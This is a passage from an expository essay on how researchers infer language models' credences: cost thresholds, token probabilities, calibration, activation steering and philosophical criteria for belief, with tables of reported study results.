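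However, agreement among the three forms is weaker evidence than it looks, because every prompt asked the model to reason before it answered. A capable model could convert a bet at 4 to 1 into a threshold of 20 per cent, write down an estimate, and compare the two. Its answers in all three forms would then depend on how it uses the same written estimate.

### Finding where a model switches

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses costs instead of percentages, in problems with known correct probabilities. The model is given a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then a new case. In separate conversations, it states the probability of a positive outcome and decides whether to label the new case positive.

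Suppose a false alarm costs 7 and a missed positive costs 3. The positive label has the lower expected cost only if (1 − *p*) × 7 is less than *p* × 3, which means that *p* must be above 0.7. Sun and colleagues used nine such thresholds. If a model chooses the positive label at thresholds up to 0.6 and the negative label from 0.7 upwards, its decisions imply a probability between 0.6 and 0.7. This method works only if the model switches once, and some models often switched back and forth. The table shows how often each model's decisions had a single switch:

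| Model | No features | One feature | Three features | Five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85.3% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 56.3% |
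| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71.4% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 44.5% |

Sun and colleagues compared stated and implied probabilities in the cases with a single switch. The two were closer for the first three models in the table than for Llama 4 or Qwen 3.6, and closer for GPT-5.5 with reasoning than without. The comparison probably makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it leaves out the cases in which their decisions were least orderly.

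In another experiment, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities it had stated earlier, without the data behind them, and asked it to choose an action. With medium reasoning, it chose the action with the lowest expected loss every time. When it worked from the data in a separate conversation, its decisions matched its stated probabilities 98.4 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, the figures were 87.7 per cent when it was given the probabilities and 87.0 per cent when it worked from the data.

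When GPT-5.5 reasons, it treats a written 0.7 as a probability of 0.7, at least when it also has a table of costs. This is good support for the assumption behind instructed thresholds. But the model was given that number, and it may not rely on the same number when it decides from the data. Sun and colleagues don't assume that a stated probability is the model's true belief.

### Probabilities from training

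Another possible anchor is the probability that a language model assigns to every possible next token as it generates text. Tokens are words or parts of words. Using these probabilities doesn't require the model to report anything or have preferences. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, and the penalty for each token is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

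Suppose a passage continues with "Yes" 70 per cent of the time and "No" otherwise. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). This is 0.61 when *q* is 0.7, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0.76 when it is 0.9. The penalty is a proper scoring rule because it is lowest when *q* matches the frequency. It also distinguishes a probability from its square, which a ranking of choices often can't do, because a *q* of 0.49, the square of 0.7, gives a higher penalty of 0.70.

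Training rewards a language model for matching its probabilities to how often a text continues in a certain way. If 70 per cent of writers repeat a popular mistake, a well-trained model will give the mistake a probability of 0.7, however confident it is that the writers are wrong. Developers train chat models further to give helpful answers, and that training may not preserve the match with frequencies.

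Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, identify another problem. Token probabilities apply to words, while credences apply to propositions. If an observer asks "Will the patch pass?", the probability of "Yes" leaves out "Sure" and "Absolutely", which mean the same. The observer could add up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, but some probability will go to irrelevant tokens like "triangle", so the totals for yes and no won't add up to 1. Dividing each by their combined total would make them add up to 1, but would ignore "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the patch. If "Yes" has a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" has 12 per cent, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. Rewording the question can change all of these figures.

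The probabilities also depend on a setting called temperature. It divides the log-odds between any two tokens, so a high temperature makes the model's output more varied. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 isn't arbitrary, because developers typically use it in training. That is a sensible reason to choose 1, but the resulting probabilities can be far from the model's success rate.

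Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured the difference using factual questions with four numbered answers, which avoids most of the trouble with synonyms. They found that a temperature of 4.1 best matched GPT-4o's token probabilities to how often it was right. With two options, that temperature would turn a probability of 0.99 into about 0.75. The training objective and the record of right answers would therefore supply very different numbers for the same signal.

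### Calibration against outcomes

Probabilities are calibrated if events given 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other figure. An observer can calibrate any signal by replacing each value with the frequency of success at that value. This method works equally well for credences, their squares, or numbers with no upper limit, so calibration picks out one scale.

That scale shows how reliable the agent is at each level of the signal, which may differ from how confident it is. Suppose the coding agent's signal is 0.99 for patches that pass three quarters of the time. If its credence is also 0.99, the agent is overconfident, and calibrating the signal to 0.75 would hide this. If its credence is 0.75, the signal exaggerates it, and calibration would give the right number. The record of passes and failures is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is true.

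The agent's behaviour might help to decide between these scales. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o four answers and a fifth option, to decline to choose among them. Its calibrated confidence was a better predictor of declining than its raw token probabilities were, with an R² of 0.153 against 0.063. This suggests that the calibrated scale is closer to the one that matters for the decision. But the comparison assumes that the log-odds of declining change linearly with confidence, and a curved relationship could favour another scale.

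Kumaran and colleagues also told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than *T* per cent confident, and varied *T* from 0 to 100. In their fitted formula, the model is equally likely to answer or decline when

*T* = 1.80 × (calibrated confidence in per cent) − 97.6.

At a calibrated confidence of 80 per cent, *T* is about 46. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o gives its own confidence too much weight relative to the threshold and has a strong general tendency to decline to answer. But the same data would also fit a model that follows the instruction and has a credence of only 0.46 on questions it gets right 80 per cent of the time.

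A single factor could explain much of the gap. For calibrated confidences of 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the formula gives switching thresholds of about 28, 46 and 64 per cent. The odds at each confidence are between 4.6 and 5.9 times the odds at the corresponding threshold. So GPT-4o could have credences that match its success rate and treat a wrong answer as roughly five times as bad as the instruction implies, or it could weigh wrong answers as instructed and have credences with odds about a fifth as high. Kumaran and colleagues suggest extra weight on wrong answers as a likely cause. The slope in the formula also varied between models, from 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B to 1.05 for DeepSeek and 1.49 for Qwen.

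Developers can also train a model to state accurate probabilities, but this may not affect its decisions much. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on forecasts of hail and measured losses on a scale where 1 is the worst possible:

| What the training rewarded | Fall in loss due to inaccurate stated probabilities | Fall in loss from the model's actual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate stated probabilities | 0.125 | 0.024 |
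| Good decisions | 0.020 | 0.184 |

These figures are for decisions the model made in a separate conversation from the one where it stated its probabilities. When the model could see its stated probability as it decided, the first kind of training reduced the loss from decisions by 0.111. So even if a model's forecasts are well calibrated, it may not act on them unless it can see them when it decides.

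### Turning confidence up and down

Researchers who can change a model's internal state have more to study than its answers. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma 3 27B's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on 50 questions it had answered correctly. They compared 25 questions where the model was much more inclined to answer than to decline with 25 where the gap was smaller. The average difference in activations between the two groups gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from the model's activations on 500 other questions.

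With no change, Gemma declined 28.2 per cent of the questions. It declined 66.5 per cent at the strongest setting for low confidence and 7.0 per cent at the strongest setting for high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67.1 per cent of the effect came from a shift of probability between declining and the real answers, and 26.2 per cent from a change in how the model turned its confidence into a decision.

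The experiment clearly shows that this direction affects whether Gemma answers, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence in the answer. To find it, Kumaran and colleagues sorted questions by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of declining, and used changes in the same difference to explain the effect. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it declined exactly when that difference was negative. A direction that represented only an inclination to decline might therefore have produced similar results.

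Other parts of the study avoid this problem by measuring confidence before the model has the option to decline. GPT-4o's confidence at that stage predicted when it would later decline. This confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easy it was to look up the answer.

None of this supplies a unit for credence. Kumaran and colleagues set the size of the change as a percentage of the model's usual activation, and doubling the change need not double the credence. They also trained a simple program to read confidence from Gemma's activations, but its numbers come from the confidence scores in its training data. Internal evidence is more useful for telling doubt from caution. If researchers could find separate signals for the two, they could test whether the coding agent holds back a patch because its credence is 0.6 or because its credence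 is 0.7 and it dislikes risk.

There may also be more than one signal of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence in words, and these ratings correlated with its token probabilities at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each measure helped predict when the model would decline, even when the other was known. Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number was enough. However, their models reasoned before answering and judged outside events, while most of Kumaran and colleagues' models answered with a single digit and judged their own answers. If two signals guide a decision, an observer would have to say which one, or what combination, counts as the credence.

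### Are the numbers credences at all?

Keeling and Street think that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally, as a claim about mental states that help cause behaviour. They find it plausible that models have such states, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not measure them accurately.

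Keeling and Street object to stated confidence because a model picks each token partly at random, so the number it outputs is one of several it could have produced. This seems a reason to ask more than once. Smolin and Wilder treat each stated probability as a noisy measurement, and it still predicts a capable model's other answers well. Keeling and Street allow that repeated answers could be informative at suitable settings, but they ask what mechanism would make those answers reflect the model's credences.

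Keeling and Street also discuss programs that predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The programs' success shows that the activations contain information about truth, but Keeling and Street point out that strong desires could carry the same information if the model tended to want things that are true. Kumaran and colleagues' later experiment provides some of the causal evidence that Keeling and Street found lacking. An internal state that changes how often a model answers plays at least one of the roles of a credence.

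Another reply is that no mechanism is needed. On an interpretationist view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. Smolin and Wilder set out to test such predictions without deciding whether the view is right. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, adds that strange enough beliefs and preferences can rationalize any behaviour, so an observer needs some standard for what a rational agent would believe. That standard could also supply numbers, but they would then depend partly on what the model *should* believe. Without other evidence of what the model actually believes, it would be hard to use those numbers to show that it is overconfident.

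Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief, and draw on experiments that show the limits of using any of them in isolation:

- **Accuracy.** It should tend to match the truth.
- **Coherence.** It should fit together with the model's other beliefs.
- **Uniformity.** It should work the same way across subjects.
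- **Use.** The model should rely on it to produce its answers and decisions.

Some of these need only the order of the values. A signal can separate truths from falsehoods and guide decisions whichever numbers the observer uses to label it. Coherence narrows the choice of scale further if it includes the laws of probability, because with three or more outcomes, most relabellings give credences that no longer add up to 1. Uniformity then allows a scale fixed on one subject to be used on another. Smolin and Wilder's predictions of the third setting from the other two are some evidence that this holds in capable models.

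The evidence on coherence is less encouraging. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), research by Freedman and Toni suggests that models can't report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence made models less confident. Smolin and Wilder reply to findings like these that people's stated probabilities are incoherent too, and that what matters is whether a belief still predicts behaviour. That is a fair defence of talking about a model's beliefs, but it gives up coherence, the criterion that would do most to determine which numbers to assign to them.

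### Whose credence is it?

A language model can run in thousands of conversations at once, all using the same weights (the numbers set in training) but each with its own text. Smolin and Wilder tested whether confidence belongs to the model as a whole or to a single conversation. They gave 30 cases from each setting to Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model reasoned about each case five separate times without having to commit to a number. Smolin and Wilder then continued each piece of reasoning five separate times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 25 stated probabilities per case.

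About half of the variation within a case came from differences in the reasoning the model was continuing. In a second experiment, the model gave all 16 outputs after the same reasoning. One set of outputs generally predicted another better, sometimes much better, when both followed the same reasoning. But outputs that followed different reasoning about the same case still predicted each other to some extent, so the model's beliefs tend to be similar across conversations.

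This affects what *z* measures in the main experiment, where each of the 16 outputs came with its own reasoning. The fitted *z* is a kind of average over conversations, so it may not match the model's credence in any one of them. Some of the apparent randomness in the model's decisions may be due to its credence differing between conversations.

A developer who wants to know how a model will treat thousands of patches needs the model's average credence and the spread around it. A user deciding whether to release one patch needs the credence of the agent that has just worked on it, which means asking in the same conversation. The answer may be wrong about the patch, but it will reflect the reasoning behind the agent's next decision.

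A third candidate is a persona, such as a character that a prompt tells the model to play. Smolin and Wilder mention this possibility but don't test it. Suppose a prompt tells the coding agent to act as a nervous junior programmer, and its stated probability falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If it still releases the same patches and takes the same bets, the persona has probably changed only how it talks. If its releases and bets change too, it may have a lower credence while playing the part, or the same credence and more caution. The observer would have to repeat the measurements while the agent plays the persona to find out which.
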